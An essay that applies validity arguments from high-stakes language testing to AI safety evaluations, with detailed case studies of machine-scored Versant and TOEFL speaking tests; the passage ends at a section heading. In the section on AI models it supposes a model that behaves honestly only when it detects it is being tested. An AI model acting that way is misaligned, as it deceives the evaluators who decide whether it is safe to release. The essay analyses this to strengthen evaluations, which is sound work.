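# Applying validity arguments from high-stakes language testing to AI safety evaluations

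## How a test score comes to support a decision

A high-stakes language test is an exam whose result changes what happens to the person who takes it. Universities use English scores to choose students, professional bodies use them to license nurses, and governments use them to grant or refuse visas. Language testers, the researchers who design and study these exams, can draw on some seventy years of work on what someone must show before a score can justify such a decision. They write out the chain of inferences from what a person did in the test to what an institution does about that person, and then evaluate each inference.

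AI developers do much the same when they test a model and use its scores to decide whether to release it. The language testers' method is useful because following it requires writing down steps that people normally take without noticing.

### What exactly is valid

Language testers define validity as the degree to which evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation or use of a test score. They object to the everyday habit of calling a test itself valid or invalid, because people can interpret the same score in different ways. If an applicant gets 22 out of 30 on a speaking test, an admissions officer may read the score as "can take part in a seminar", while a hospital manager may read it as "can calm a frightened patient". These are different claims based on the same recording and score, and a study that supports the seminar claim may have no bearing on the hospital one.

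Three American professional associations publish the field's main rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and in the 2014 edition they call it incorrect to use the phrase "the validity of the test" without qualification. Language-testing researchers still use it. Kim and Baghestani (2025), in *How Many Language Testing Publications Use "the Unqualified Phrase 'the Validity of the Test'"?*, reviewed 449 articles that mention validity in two major language-testing journals between 2011 and 2022, and found the phrase or a close variant in 119 of them. In 32 of these, the writers also discussed validity in terms of interpretation and use, so some of them probably knew the phrase was loose shorthand.

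### From correlations to arguments

For roughly the first half of the twentieth century, testers used a simpler check. They correlated a test's scores with some other measure of the same thing, which they called the criterion. Lauwaert, in *On Validity* (2023), quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1946 version: "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Lauwaert also lists problems with this approach. A good criterion may be hard to find. The criterion may itself be a poor measure, so it needs its own criterion, and so on without end. And a low correlation doesn't show whether the test or the criterion is at fault.

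Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with qualities for which no satisfactory criterion exists. They called such a quality a construct, an attribute that the tester postulates in people and expects to see reflected in their test performance. Spoken English and honesty are both constructs. Their main illustration is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that coefficient is nearly all there is to report. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider rival explanations for the correlation. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

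To choose between these readings, Cronbach and Meehl add more results to their example. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate somewhat with career aims, so that reading looks weak. No single correlation is enough to decide the question, so the case for the anxiety reading builds up from several findings that it predicts and its rivals don't.

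Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the TOEFL English test, redefined construct validity in a 1989 handbook chapter as the whole of validity rather than one kind among several. His 1995 article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restates this view. It treats expert reviews of a test's content, and correlations between scores and later outcomes, as evidence for one overall judgment about whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether they may act on it.

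Messick named two ways a score can mislead. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test omits important parts of the construct. In a speaking test where candidates talk into a microphone and nobody answers, a candidate who gives good monologues will do well even if they cannot handle a follow-up question. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons other than the construct. If a speaking task requires candidates to describe a line graph, a fluent speaker who reads graphs badly may fall silent and lose marks. Irrelevant variance can also raise scores, as when a candidate has practised on the same graph the week before.

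What counts as irrelevant depends on what the tester claims to measure. Skill at reading graphs is irrelevant to a measure of spoken English but relevant to a measure of "ability to present scientific results". Messick called the issue tricky and contentious, and thought only evidence and argument about the particular construct could settle it.

Messick also wanted testers to examine a test's effects, including whom it keeps out, what teachers start to teach, and whether the promised benefits appear. Testers often use the term "consequential validity" for the part of the case for a test that concerns these effects, although Messick refused to make it a separate type of validity. In his view, bad effects count against validity only when they result from a defect in the measurement. Suppose that applicants from one region fail a speaking test more often than others do. If they really speak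 less English on average, the refusals raise a question of social policy, but the interpretation of the scores can stand. If they fail because raters cannot follow an unfamiliar accent, the harm counts against validity. Not everyone accepts even this limited role for effects. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, treats the meaning of scores and the defence of their use as separate concerns.

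Messick left testers with a demanding ideal and little advice on where to begin. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that testers could find much better advice in the literature on how to collect each kind of evidence than on which kind to collect. He compared the situation to an old joke about a pilot who has lost his radio and compass but tells the passengers they are making excellent time. Without guidance on which evidence they need, Kane warned, testers will tend to gather whatever is easiest to get and treat it as the answer.

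Kane's remedy was to start by writing out the interpretation as an argument. He distinguished the interpretive argument, which is the stated chain of inferences from test performance to a conclusion or decision, from the validity argument, which appraises that chain by weighing the evidence for and against each step. The appraisal covers the chain's coherence and completeness as well as the plausibility of each step, because unstated steps go unchecked. Writing out the interpretive argument also helps researchers see which assumptions are weakest and most need study. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) renamed the interpretive argument the "interpretation/use argument", which gives the uses of scores the same weight as their meanings.

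Rival theories of validity exist, but many language testers now plan their research using Kane's approach. Chapelle and Voss, in *Introduction to Validity Argument in Language Testing and Assessment* (2021), concede that some colleagues find the approach difficult, partly because it requires them to state the basis for an interpretation in more detail than they are used to.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

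Language testers set out a single step of the argument using a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin thought that formal logic, with its premises and conclusions, poorly matched how people defend claims in law, science or ordinary life. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the scheme, explain its parts through the questions a challenger might ask.

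Suppose someone claims that an applicant can follow a lecture in English. The claim rests on data, in this case her test score of 22. The warrant is a general rule that justifies drawing this kind of conclusion from this kind of data. Here it might be that people who score 21 or more on the test can generally follow lectures. If someone doubts the warrant, its defender has to produce backing, such as a study of whether earlier test takers could follow lectures. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant no longer justifies the conclusion, such as the applicant having seen the questions beforehand. Because rebuttals are always possible, the claim usually carries a qualifier such as "presumably".

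The scheme separates doubts that people might otherwise confuse and that need different replies. A critic who suspects a clerical error is questioning the data, one who thinks the follow-up study was too small is questioning the backing, and one who has heard about leaked questions is offering a rebuttal. What counts as backing also differs between fields. For example, a lawyer may cite a statute where a tester needs statistics.

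It takes more than one warrant to justify admitting someone to a university on the basis of a recorded spoken answer. The designers of the TOEFL iBT, the internet-based version that ETS launched in 2005, first looked to theories of language proficiency for a foundation. When problems arose, they turned to the argument that would justify interpreting the scores. Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson (2008) set out that argument in six steps: domain description, scoring, generalization, explanation, extrapolation and decision. They call the scoring step "evaluation", which is an awkward term in AI because there an evaluation is the whole test.

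### One recorded answer, followed to the end

The applicant, test and university in this example are invented, but several of the studies are real. The applicant sits at a computer with a headset, hears one minute of a lecture on soil erosion and has one minute to summarise it aloud. The test has six such tasks, each marked from 0 to 5, for a total out of 30. She gets 4 for the soil erosion task and 22 overall. Her total is above the university's cut score of 21, the score at which its decision changes, so the university admits her.

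The domain description step comes before the test taker says anything. Its warrant is that tasks like these call on the English that students need at university. A rebuttal would be that seminars are full of interruptions and questions, and the tasks have none. Suitable evidence is research on how students use the language. ETS's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Interpretation and Use of TOEFL iBT Scores* (November 2024 version) includes a survey in which teachers and students judged the importance of various language tasks, and a collection of 1.67 million words of speech from four universities. The test's designers modelled their listening passages on this speech but didn't use the original recordings, because many of them required some mathematics or a knowledge of American culture. They gave up some realism to keep out irrelevant variance. Test designers often make this trade, and it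 is fair to ask how much realism any test has given up.

The scoring inference goes from her performance to a score that correctly records its quality. Its warrant is that scorers who follow the marking guide give an answer the mark it deserves. This might not hold if a fan was humming next to the microphone, or if a computer program marked the answer using a proxy feature, a measurable property such as word count that a scorer uses in place of the quality itself. To check, the testing company could have experts re-mark a sample of recordings without seeing the original marks, and compare the disagreements across accents and recording conditions. The warrant also depends on how the marking guide was developed. ETS reports that groups of experts proposed criteria for the TOEFL after reviewing answers to pilot tasks, and that the developers tested these criteria in field studies and revised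 them.

Suppose the other five marks were right, as the 4 for her soil answer was. She might still not have scored 22 on another day. The generalization inference leads from her observed score to the score she could expect over similar tasks, occasions and scorers. The warrant is that six tasks are enough to estimate that expected score reliably, and the rebuttal is that she was lucky with her topics.

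Suppose repeated testing shows that one person's totals vary around her own average with a standard deviation of 2 points. Her 22 is then only half a standard deviation above the cut score. If the errors follow a normal curve, and the university knows nothing else about her, the chance that her true average is below 21 is about 31%. Using twelve tasks instead of six, with the total rescaled to 30, would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4 and the chance to only about 24%, provided that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. People other than the test's owner can also raise rebuttals at this step. *The Telephone Standard Speaking Test* (2021), a chapter in Chapelle and Voss's collection, presents the work of an outside evaluator who had concerns about the consistency of scores on a speaking test that candidates take by telephone.

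Next comes the explanation inference, from the expected score to the construct that supposedly produces it. The warrant is that people get steady scores of around 22 because of their ability in spoken academic English. If the applicant has memorised an all-purpose speech ("The speaker makes several important points about this topic...") and drops a few words from each recording into it, her scores will be steady because the trick works every time. Repeated testing therefore won't reveal that her scores come from the memorised speech rather than her ability.

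Evidence for explanation has to concern the performances themselves. ETS cites a study by Brown, Iwashita and McNamara of 200 speech samples from prototype TOEFL tasks, at five levels of proficiency. Samples with higher scores were more fluent and grammatically accurate, with better pronunciation, more sophisticated vocabulary and more relevant content. One would expect this pattern if the scores reflected speaking ability, although the qualities varied only modestly from level to level. An unexpected follow-up question would be a better check for the memorised speech.

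The extrapolation inference goes from test performance to performance in the setting of interest, here the seminar room. Its warrant is that students who speak well enough in the test speak well enough in class, but even real ability may not carry over from one to the other. Chapelle and Voss offer grounds for a rebuttal when they observe that scores from tasks in which people talk to an interactive computer program can differ from scores for monologue or face-to-face speech. To test the warrant, the university could ask lecturers to rate new students' contributions after one term, without telling them the scores, and see whether the ratings rise with the scores. ETS cites similar evidence for the TOEFL, including relationships with grades, course placements and universities' own assessments of international teaching assistants. Such studies can't show how the refused applicants would have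 done.

The decision inference leads from the interpreted score to an action. The university now has reason to believe that the applicant can cope in a seminar, but it still needs a warrant for admitting applicants who score 21 and refusing those who score 20. Kane stressed that this kind of step brings in assumptions about the relative value of different outcomes. The university might admit a student who then fails or refuse one who would have thrived, and no correlation can show which mistake is worse. A rebuttal might be that the applicant's chemistry course involves little discussion, or that a term of English lessons would serve applicants who score 19 better than a refusal. The relevant evidence is how students just above the cut score fared, what effect other cut scores would have had, and what the alternatives cost.

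### Why one bad step is enough

If the university discovers that the candidate memorised her speech, her score is no longer a reason to think that she can speak academic English. The score then no longer supports admitting her, even if the tasks were realistic, the marks accurate, the totals stable and the cut score sensible. More precise marking would not fix this, because the marks would still measure how well she recited.

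The same is true of probabilities. If the conclusion needs every step to hold, the chance that all of them hold can't exceed the chance of the least certain one. If five steps each have a 99% chance of holding and the sixth has a 10% chance, the chance that all six hold is at most 10%, however the steps depend on one another. The average of the six is 84%, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to all hold. A testing company that publishes a hundred studies of scorer agreement and none of extrapolation makes a similar mistake, because it lets strong evidence for one step make up for missing evidence for another.

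A conclusion can be true even if an inference in the chain leading to it fails. The applicant may speak excellent English and have memorised her speech out of nerves, but the university cannot learn that from her score. A failed inference is also different from a missing type of evidence. Messick allowed that testers sometimes have to do without a particular kind of study, for instance because the sample would be too small, and may then rely more on other evidence. But that evidence has to bear on the same inference, so strong results on scoring cannot make up for weak ones on explanation.

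### The same steps for an AI model

In AI testing, a benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or track progress. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it admits a mistake that its user would otherwise miss. A computer can easily score some answers by running a program or comparing two numbers. For long, open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second language model (a system trained to produce text) score the transcript against written criteria.

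The works on language testing do not discuss the release of AI models, so the comparison is an analogy. It is a reasonable one because Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour or performance, and explicitly included attributes of objects and institutions as well as people.

In an invented case, a developer builds 500 simulated office tasks in which a model makes a mistake and could hide it from its user. A grading model reads the transcripts and finds concealment in 2 of them (0.4%). The developer has set its cut score at 1%, so it announces that the model is safe to release. The table gives the interpretive argument it would need to support that announcement.

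| Step | Warrant | Possible rebuttal | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain description | The tasks resemble the situations in which concealment could do harm after release | Customers will leave the model to work alone for days, and no task lasts longer than an hour | Records from trial users; specialists' lists of harmful situations |
| Scoring | The grading model flags concealment when it occurs and only then | The grader overlooks omissions in long, confident reports | Experts grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts |
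| Generalization | The rate would stay near 0.4% over other tasks, wordings, runs and graders | Small changes of wording move the rate a great deal | New tasks, repeated runs, a second grader |
| Explanation | The low rate comes from a tendency to be honest about mistakes | The model recognised the test, or had met similar tasks in training | Trials with and without signs of a test; tasks that are new to the model |
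| Extrapolation | The model will also admit mistakes to real users | Real users supply different tools, goals and pressures | Close monitoring during a limited release |
| Decision | Release at a rate below 1% does more good than delay or restricted access | A single concealed error could be catastrophic, or the model is dangerous in some other way | Estimates of harm; comparison with the alternatives; tests for other dangers |

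The generalization step is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Two cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%, by the usual 95% interval, so a model with a true rate above the 1% limit could have passed by chance. The interval also assumes that the 500 tasks are a random sample of the work the model will do, which they almost certainly aren't.

The analogy is probably weakest at explanation. A person with poor English cannot decide to speak it well during a test, so a high speaking score is hard to get without the ability, short of cheating or a badly made task. A tendency such as honesty is easier to fake, because a model could be honest whenever it detects a test and dishonest otherwise, and still get the same score as an honest model. The developer's critics can therefore cite evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as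 a rebuttal. Speaking examiners seldom have to worry about this problem, but psychologists who use questionnaires to measure honesty in job applicants are more familiar with it.

In capability evaluations, unlike language tests, the more dangerous error is a score that is too low. A nervous applicant who does worse on a language test than she could is the main person harmed by the error. But when a developer tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a low score counts in favour of release, so anything that lowers it, from clumsy instructions to missing software tools, makes the model look safer than it is. Messick's term for this problem is construct-irrelevant difficulty.

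The word "safe" also covers much more than "can take part in a seminar". The 500 office tasks provide evidence about only one tendency. A model that never hides a mistake might still competently help somebody build a weapon, so the developer needs a separate chain for each serious kind of harm, and the claim of safety holds only if every chain does. Leaving one out is construct underrepresentation on a large scale, and it is hard to spot from the scores because a harm that nobody tested for produces no bad results.

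## Speaking tests designed around machine scoring: Versant and TOEFL

Human examiners are expensive and often disagree, so testing companies have worked since the 1990s on getting computers to mark spoken English. A computer does this best when it can compare the recording with a list of likely answers, and no such list exists for a real conversation. Versant's developers dealt with this by writing tasks that a computer could score. ETS instead kept the TOEFL's open-ended speaking tasks for years while it improved a program for scoring them, but in January 2026 it launched a version of the exam in which candidates repeat sentences, as they do in Versant.

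Both companies have published evidence on the scoring inference, much of it showing that the computer's scores agree with those of human raters. Critics mostly object to a later step, the extrapolation from performance on these tasks to the ability to take part in a conversation.

### How Versant scores speech

Versant, now sold by Pearson, began as PhonePass, a ten-minute telephone test devised by the Californian company Ordinate. Pearson's exam for university and visa applicants, PTE Academic, uses scoring derived from it. In *Computer Estimation of Spoken Language Skills*, Bernstein, Todic and colleagues defined the construct as "facility in spoken English", the ability to understand speech on everyday topics and respond intelligibly at a conversational pace. They deliberately excluded social skills, higher reasoning and knowledge of the world. They also did not intend the test to distinguish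 between advanced speakers by how persuasive they are or how well they handle cultural nuance.

Pearson's *Versant English Test* (2022) describes a version that takes about 15 minutes and has about 63 items.

| Task | Items | Example | Does the computer score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sentence aloud | 8 | "He wants to move out of that neighborhood." | Yes |
| Repeat a sentence | 16 | "Let's meet again in two weeks." | Yes |
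| Answer in a word or short phrase | 24 | "How many months are in a year and a half?" | Yes |
| Build a sentence from three phrases | 10 | "we wondered / would fit in here / whether the new piano" | Yes |
| Retell a short story | 3 | Three girls find a bird stuck in the mud | Yes |
| Give an opinion | 2 | Has television been good or bad for family life? | No |

Pearson argues that to repeat a sentence longer than about seven syllables, people have to recognise the words and group them into phrases, because they can't hold so many separate sounds in mind. Repeating a very short sentence may be a test of memory or mimicry. Someone who knows no Hungarian might manage to repeat a two-word greeting but would almost immediately lose track of a fifteen-word sentence.

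Developers do most of the scoring work before a candidate sits the test. For each item, they record native speakers and learners, transcribe the responses and build a network of expected answers. Bernstein and colleagues used more than 370 native speakers and 2,700 learners for this. The speech recogniser, which turns sound into words, then only has to match a new recording against the expected answers. *The psycholinguistic approach to speaking assessment* reports a November 2012 interview in which Alistair Van Moere, the Pearson vice president responsible for the test, told Batty that when a candidate repeats a sentence, the program is aligning speech with a known pattern more than recognising it.

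In *Automatic Assessment of Spoken Modern Standard Arabic*, which describes a sister test, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues say that predictable answers help in two ways. The recogniser makes fewer mistakes about which words the candidate said. Even when it would have got the words right anyway, knowing the target sentence makes scoring more precise, because the program can compare each syllable and pause with how other people said the same sentence.

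Half of the overall Versant score is for content. If the target is "we wondered whether the new piano would fit in here" and the candidate says "we wonder the new piano fit in here", the program counts the words that are missing, added or wrong. Candidates get different items, drawn at random from a large pool, so the scoring also has to allow for difficulty. Pearson estimates difficulty with a Rasch model, which places people and items on one scale. In the model's simplest form, the chance that a person of ability *θ* correctly answers an item of difficulty *b* is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)). This is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Eight correct answers out of ten hard items therefore indicate more ability than eight out of ten easy ones. Pearson uses a variant that gives partial credit, so a response with one error scores higher than a response with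 five.

The other half is for manner, which means fluency and pronunciation. The program measures how long the candidate takes to start speaking, how fast they speak, where they pause and for how long, and how they stress words and form individual sounds. To combine these measurements into a mark for fluency, the developers asked trained people to rate thousands of recordings, then fitted a statistical model that predicts those ratings from the measurements, so that no person needs to listen to a new candidate. For PhonePass, human graders supplied over 129,000 such ratings.

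The two opinion questions are the part of the test most like ordinary conversation, but they don't count towards the score. Pearson collects the answers so that an employer or university can listen to them.

### The evidence that the scores are good

Pearson compared the computer's overall scores with human scores for 143 candidates and found a correlation of 0.97. For the four subscores, the correlation ranged from 0.88 for pronunciation to 0.97 for sentence mastery. Pearson calculated the human scores from the same test responses, with people instead of the computer transcribing the words and rating fluency and pronunciation, so they are not an examiner's opinion of how well somebody speaks English. The 0.97 shows that the program transcribes and grades these answers much as careful people would, which is what the scoring inference needs, but not that the answers are good evidence of speaking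 ability. Bernstein and colleagues made a similar point about reliability, warning that a reliable score might be "a consistent measure of the wrong thing".

The evidence for generalization is also good, with one gap. When 140 adult learners took three versions of the test in one session, their scores on any two versions correlated at 0.97, and the group's average barely moved (44.5, 45.0 and 44.7 on a scale from 20 to 80). But a single session shows little about how much a person's score changes from one day to another.

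For the explanation inference, Pearson needs to rule out explanations of the scores other than language ability, most obviously memory. It points out that nearly all native speakers get high scores. Fewer than 5% of 775 native speakers scored below 68, and only about 5% of 603 learners scored above it. Pearson reasons that if the test depended heavily on memory, native speakers with poor memories would do badly and native speakers' scores would spread out. The way Pearson selects items weakens this argument. It keeps an item only if at least 90% of a reference group of educated native speakers can answer it, so the items are too easy to reveal differences in memory among native speakers. Memory might still matter for learners, who have to hold on to the sounds for longer while working out what they mean.

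More useful evidence comes from people who took Versant and another speaking test. Pearson lists correlations from 0.75 to 0.94. One of the lowest comes from 51 people who also had an oral proficiency interview with US government examiners. But the examiners' ratings correlated only about 0.76 with each other, so the computer's scores agreed with their ratings about as well as those ratings agreed with each other. With 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.85. *Developing and Validating an Automated Test of Spoken MSA* (Bernstein, Cheng and colleagues, 2008) reported a correlation of 0.87 with the same kind of interview for 118 people who took an Arabic version, and 0.92 for 37 who took a Spanish one.

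Pearson also asked raters to grade answers to the opinion questions, which the computer does not score. These grades correlated 0.88 with the computer's scores, which suggests that people who repeat sentences well also tend to speak well in their own words. However, the sample included native speakers, and adding a group who are excellent at both tasks raises the correlation. Pearson left native speakers out of its comparison of human and machine scores for that reason.

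### The dispute about repeating sentences

Chun, an applied linguist, objected in articles from 2006 and 2008 that Versant's tasks are unlike real communication. In *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, a report from the competing exam IELTS, Ren and Blackhurst (2026) draw on these articles to argue that a candidate can succeed by repeating faithfully, without having to formulate a message, negotiate its meaning or adapt it to a listener. In Messick's terms, the charge is construct underrepresentation. For example, a nurse has to notice that a patient has misunderstood and try again in other words, and no Versant task requires this.

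Downey and colleagues defended the test in a 2008 reply. Pearson still cites them for the argument that sentences without context make better use of testing time, since candidates spend less time working out an imaginary situation and more time speaking. Pearson adds that such sentences keep out irrelevant variance. A role-play about returning a faulty kettle, unlike a sentence to repeat, partly tests whether the candidate knows how shops handle complaints.

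The developers' main defence is that the tasks predict how well someone converses, even though they don't resemble conversation. Van Moere compared Versant to a blood pressure check, which takes a minute and doesn't require the doctor to watch the patient climb a mountain. Bernstein and colleagues had earlier proposed a mechanism. People have limited attention, and someone who is struggling to find words has little left for building an argument or noticing the mood in the room. As basic processing becomes automatic, more attention is available for everything else.

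Bernstein and colleagues based this idea on two experiments with synthetic speech. In the first, students understood paragraphs read by a machine about as well as paragraphs read by a person. In the second, the students also had to remember digits while listening, and their understanding of the synthetic speech fell sharply. Decoding the robotic voice had taken extra effort in both experiments, but it only affected understanding when the students had a second task. Bernstein and colleagues suggested testing the idea directly for speech, by giving a highly skilled speaker a difficult second task and measuring whether what they say becomes less coherent, but reported no results.

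Van Moere had previously run group discussion tests for thousands of students at a Japanese university, in which three or four students talked while two raters scored them. With Kobayashi, he found that students who spoke more got significantly higher scores than equally proficient students who spoke less. With Bonk, he found that outgoing students did better than shy ones, and Ockey later found much the same in a more rigorous study. Scores also varied a lot from one occasion to the next. Van Moere described a crisis of faith about whether anyone could reliably measure conversation. At first he too thought that Versant was "just repeating sentences", and he took about a year to change his mind.

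His findings challenge the assumption that human raters and lifelike tasks are enough to make a test valid, but they don't show that repeating sentences is better. It is also debatable whether talkativeness is irrelevant. A university might want to know which students will speak up in seminars, but if it wants to know who *could* contribute, it should worry that shy students lose marks.

Much of the dispute with Chun is also about what belongs in the construct. Van Moere suspects that a large part of what communicative testers want to measure isn't knowledge of English. In his view, a person who organises ideas well in Japanese will do so in English once they have the words, and choosing a suitably polite phrase takes grammar plus emotional intelligence. If he is right, Versant's omissions mostly remove irrelevant variance; otherwise, they leave out part of the ability that employers are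 paying to measure. He wanted research to settle how much each component contributes, and he recommended using tests like Versant alongside communicative ones.

He also said that Pearson designs tests to include more of what the machine is good at and less of what it isn't, and admitted that this sometimes means "restricting our construct". He didn't think this was a serious limitation, since every test trades off length, reliability and variety. AI developers are similarly tempted to fill a benchmark with software tasks because a program can check the answers.

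The blood pressure analogy has a weakness that Van Moere didn't discuss. Blood pressure is a good sign of fitness partly because few people train specifically to improve their reading. If candidates spend six months practising sentence repetition, their scores may go up by more than their conversation improves. A correlation measured before candidates practised this way would then overstate how well scores indicate conversational ability. Pearson's study of repeated testing shows that taking the test twice in an afternoon doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out an effect from coaching.

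### Why agreement with raters isn't enough

*Considerations in the development and validation of automated speaking assessment* points out that developers of automated speaking tests use agreement with human raters as key evidence. This assumes that the raters' scores capture the right qualities. Even if those scores are reasonably good, the machine's scores may not be related to real-life speaking in the same way.

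Suppose that machine scores correlate 0.97 with human ratings, and that the ratings correlate 0.6 with some measure of success in real conversations. The 0.6 is invented. It is tempting to conclude that the machine's scores must also correlate about 0.6 with success. In fact, if two of the three correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can be anything in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

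Here *ab* is 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the square root is √(0.059 × 0.64) = 0.19, so the machine's correlation with success can be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.78.

The range is so wide because a correlation of 0.97 means the machine's scores share 94% of their variance with the ratings (0.97 squared), leaving 6% that comes from something else. If that 6% is random noise, the correlation with success is 0.58. The correlation is higher if the 6% reflects something useful that raters miss, such as tiny hesitations that show how hard a speaker is working. It is lower if the 6% reflects a trick that raises the machine's score, such as rapid rote delivery, and the people who use the trick tend to cope badly in conversation. At the two ends of the range, the leftover part of the machine's score correlates perfectly, positively or negatively, with the part of success that the ratings don't explain.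 These extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires data on success, which studies of raters can't supply.

A correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference between machine and human scores. If the machine scored everyone five points lower than the raters did, the correlation would still be 0.97, but many more people would fall below a cut score.

The same reasoning applies when one AI model grades another. In the earlier example of simulated office tasks, even near-perfect agreement between the grading model and experts would not show whether the tested model hides mistakes from real customers.

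### From SpeechRater to a new TOEFL

At first, ETS tried to automate the scoring of unpredictable speech. Its program, SpeechRater, scored spontaneous answers like those TOEFL candidates give, and ETS began using it in an online practice test in late 2006. *Automated Scoring of Spontaneous Speech Using SpeechRater v1.0* (Xi, Higgins and colleagues, 2008) sets out the validity considerations behind the program, including the context in which people would use the scores.

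SpeechRater worked in three stages, according to *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses*. A filter first removed recordings that the program couldn't sensibly score, such as those with a silent candidate or an equipment failure. A scoring model then estimated the mark a human would give, using measures of fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. Finally, the program added up the marks for six answers and calculated a range within which the candidate's total probably lay.

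Its developers thought it good enough for practice but did not use it for the real exam. It couldn't judge intonation or whether the candidate had developed the topic appropriately, and it agreed with human raters less well than they agreed with each other. Cheng and colleagues cite early ETS results that show how much the predictability of answers matters. Machine and human scores correlated 0.69 when candidates described a picture but only 0.50 when they gave an opinion, although human raters didn't agree very well on the opinion answers either.

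ETS kept working on the gaps. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) lists new measures of rhythm, intonation, content and coherence, and better filters. From 1 August 2019, SpeechRater helped score the real exam. TOEFL Resources, a website about the test, quotes ETS as saying that a human rater and SpeechRater now both rated every speaking response. The human judged content, meaning and language as a whole, and SpeechRater analysed linguistic features. This division was sensible because the human covered the part of the construct that the program was worst at.

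ETS changed both the tasks and the scoring of the TOEFL in January 2026. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a speaking section with two tasks. In Listen and Repeat, the candidate repeats seven sentences of increasing length that together form, for example, a guided tour of a zoo. *2026 TOEFL iBT*, by Turkish university staff who attended an ETS event (Gün Alayafı, Ertuğan and Demirdirek), reports that the sentences range from 6 to 19 syllables. In Take an Interview, the candidate answers four questions from a recorded interviewer, first about personal experience and then about opinions. Each of the eleven answers gets 0 to 5 points, so repeated sentences account for 35 of the 55 raw points.

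The recorded interviewer can't react to what the candidate says. In ETS's sample script, the interviewer responds to an answer about city life with "Good points" and moves on, regardless of what the candidate said. The test therefore still lacks the follow-up question that might expose a memorised speech.

### What people still score

According to the manual, human raters produce the ratings that ETS uses to train its scoring engines. They also score responses when the engine has low confidence or runs into difficulty, and they regularly review a random sample of responses to check quality and help update the engines.

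The manual says that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, but it doesn't say how many of the eleven answers they score or how often the engine's score is the only one. Gün Alayafı and colleagues write that ETS representatives told them that not every response would necessarily get human review, and that the proportion reviewed isn't public. The 2019 guarantee that a person would rate every spoken answer no longer appears to apply.

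This matters more for speaking than for writing. Across 1,521 spoken responses, Manna and colleagues found that the engine's scores correlated 0.89 with the average of two human ratings, while the two humans' ratings correlated 0.96 with each other. For writing, the engine agreed with human ratings about as well as a second human did (0.86 against 0.85). If ratings again correlated 0.6 with real-life success, an engine that correlates 0.89 with them could correlate anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90 with success. The 0.89 isn't directly comparable to Versant's 0.97, because ETS compared single responses and Pearson compared whole-test totals, in which many errors cancel out. The 0.89 also pools both tasks. Repeated sentences should be easier to score, so agreement on the interview answers may be lower than 0.89, but the manual doesn't report it separately.

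### ETS's case and a competitor's reply

ETS's *Inside the TOEFL iBT Updates* (2026) defends the new design partly on grounds of generalization. It argues that many short, varied tasks give a steadier score than an hour-long essay marked from 1 to 5. The essay may look authentic, but it samples one kind of writing, yields a single mark and penalizes a good writer who draws a bad topic. In the speaking section, ETS says, repetition measures the underlying skills and the interview measures communication.

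ETS also has evidence on extrapolation. Isbell and Crowther, at the University of Hawai'i, compared scores on the two tasks with performance on two communicative tasks like those teachers assign in class. Listen and Repeat scores correlated 0.84 with each classroom task, and interview scores correlated 0.83 to 0.85. Agreement with raters can't replace this kind of study. The result is awkward for Chun's side of the dispute, because repeating sentences predicted classroom speaking as well as answering questions did. The study doesn't show whether the result will last once candidates know that most of the raw points come from repetition and their teachers start drilling it.

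Ren and Blackhurst, writing for IELTS in February 2026, are much more critical. IELTS competes with the TOEFL for the same applicants, and its speaking test is a live interview of 11 to 14 minutes with a human examiner, so it gains if universities distrust machine-scored repetition. ETS just as obviously gains if they trust it. Some of the report's points are easy to check against ETS's manual, but others are judgments about what a speaking test should measure.

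Ren and Blackhurst judge that Listen and Repeat places demands on attention and working memory but involves very little of what people do when they construct a message or manage an exchange. They conclude that the task gives only narrow evidence about speaking ability. They don't discuss the Hawai'i correlations, which suggest that narrow evidence can still predict a good deal.

Their point about the interview is harder to dismiss. The marking guide requires an answer that addresses the question and elaborates on it. For interview answers, the manual lists measures of speaking rate, pauses, pronunciation, range of vocabulary, grammar and connecting words, but none that clearly checks whether the candidate answered the question. It does list similarity to the prompt for the emails and discussion posts in the writing section. If the interview list were complete, a candidate could answer a question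 about parks with a fluent, well-connected speech about football and lose few marks. The list may not be complete, since the manual calls the entries examples and ETS had developed measures of content for SpeechRater years earlier. Human raters might also catch such an answer if the engine flagged it. ETS could settle the matter by publishing the engine's scores for fluent answers to the wrong question.

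Ren and Blackhurst also argue that the test has changed so much that old and new scores no longer mean the same thing, and they warn against relying on old conversion tables. This affects the decision inference. A university that used to require 21 out of 30 for speaking now has to choose a cut score on a scale from 1 to 6. It can use a conversion table to find the new score that is about as hard to get as the old one. But the old exam had candidates listen to part of a lecture and summarise it aloud, and the new one doesn't, so meeting the converted score doesn't show that a student can do that.

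## The Pearson Test of English and Australian visas

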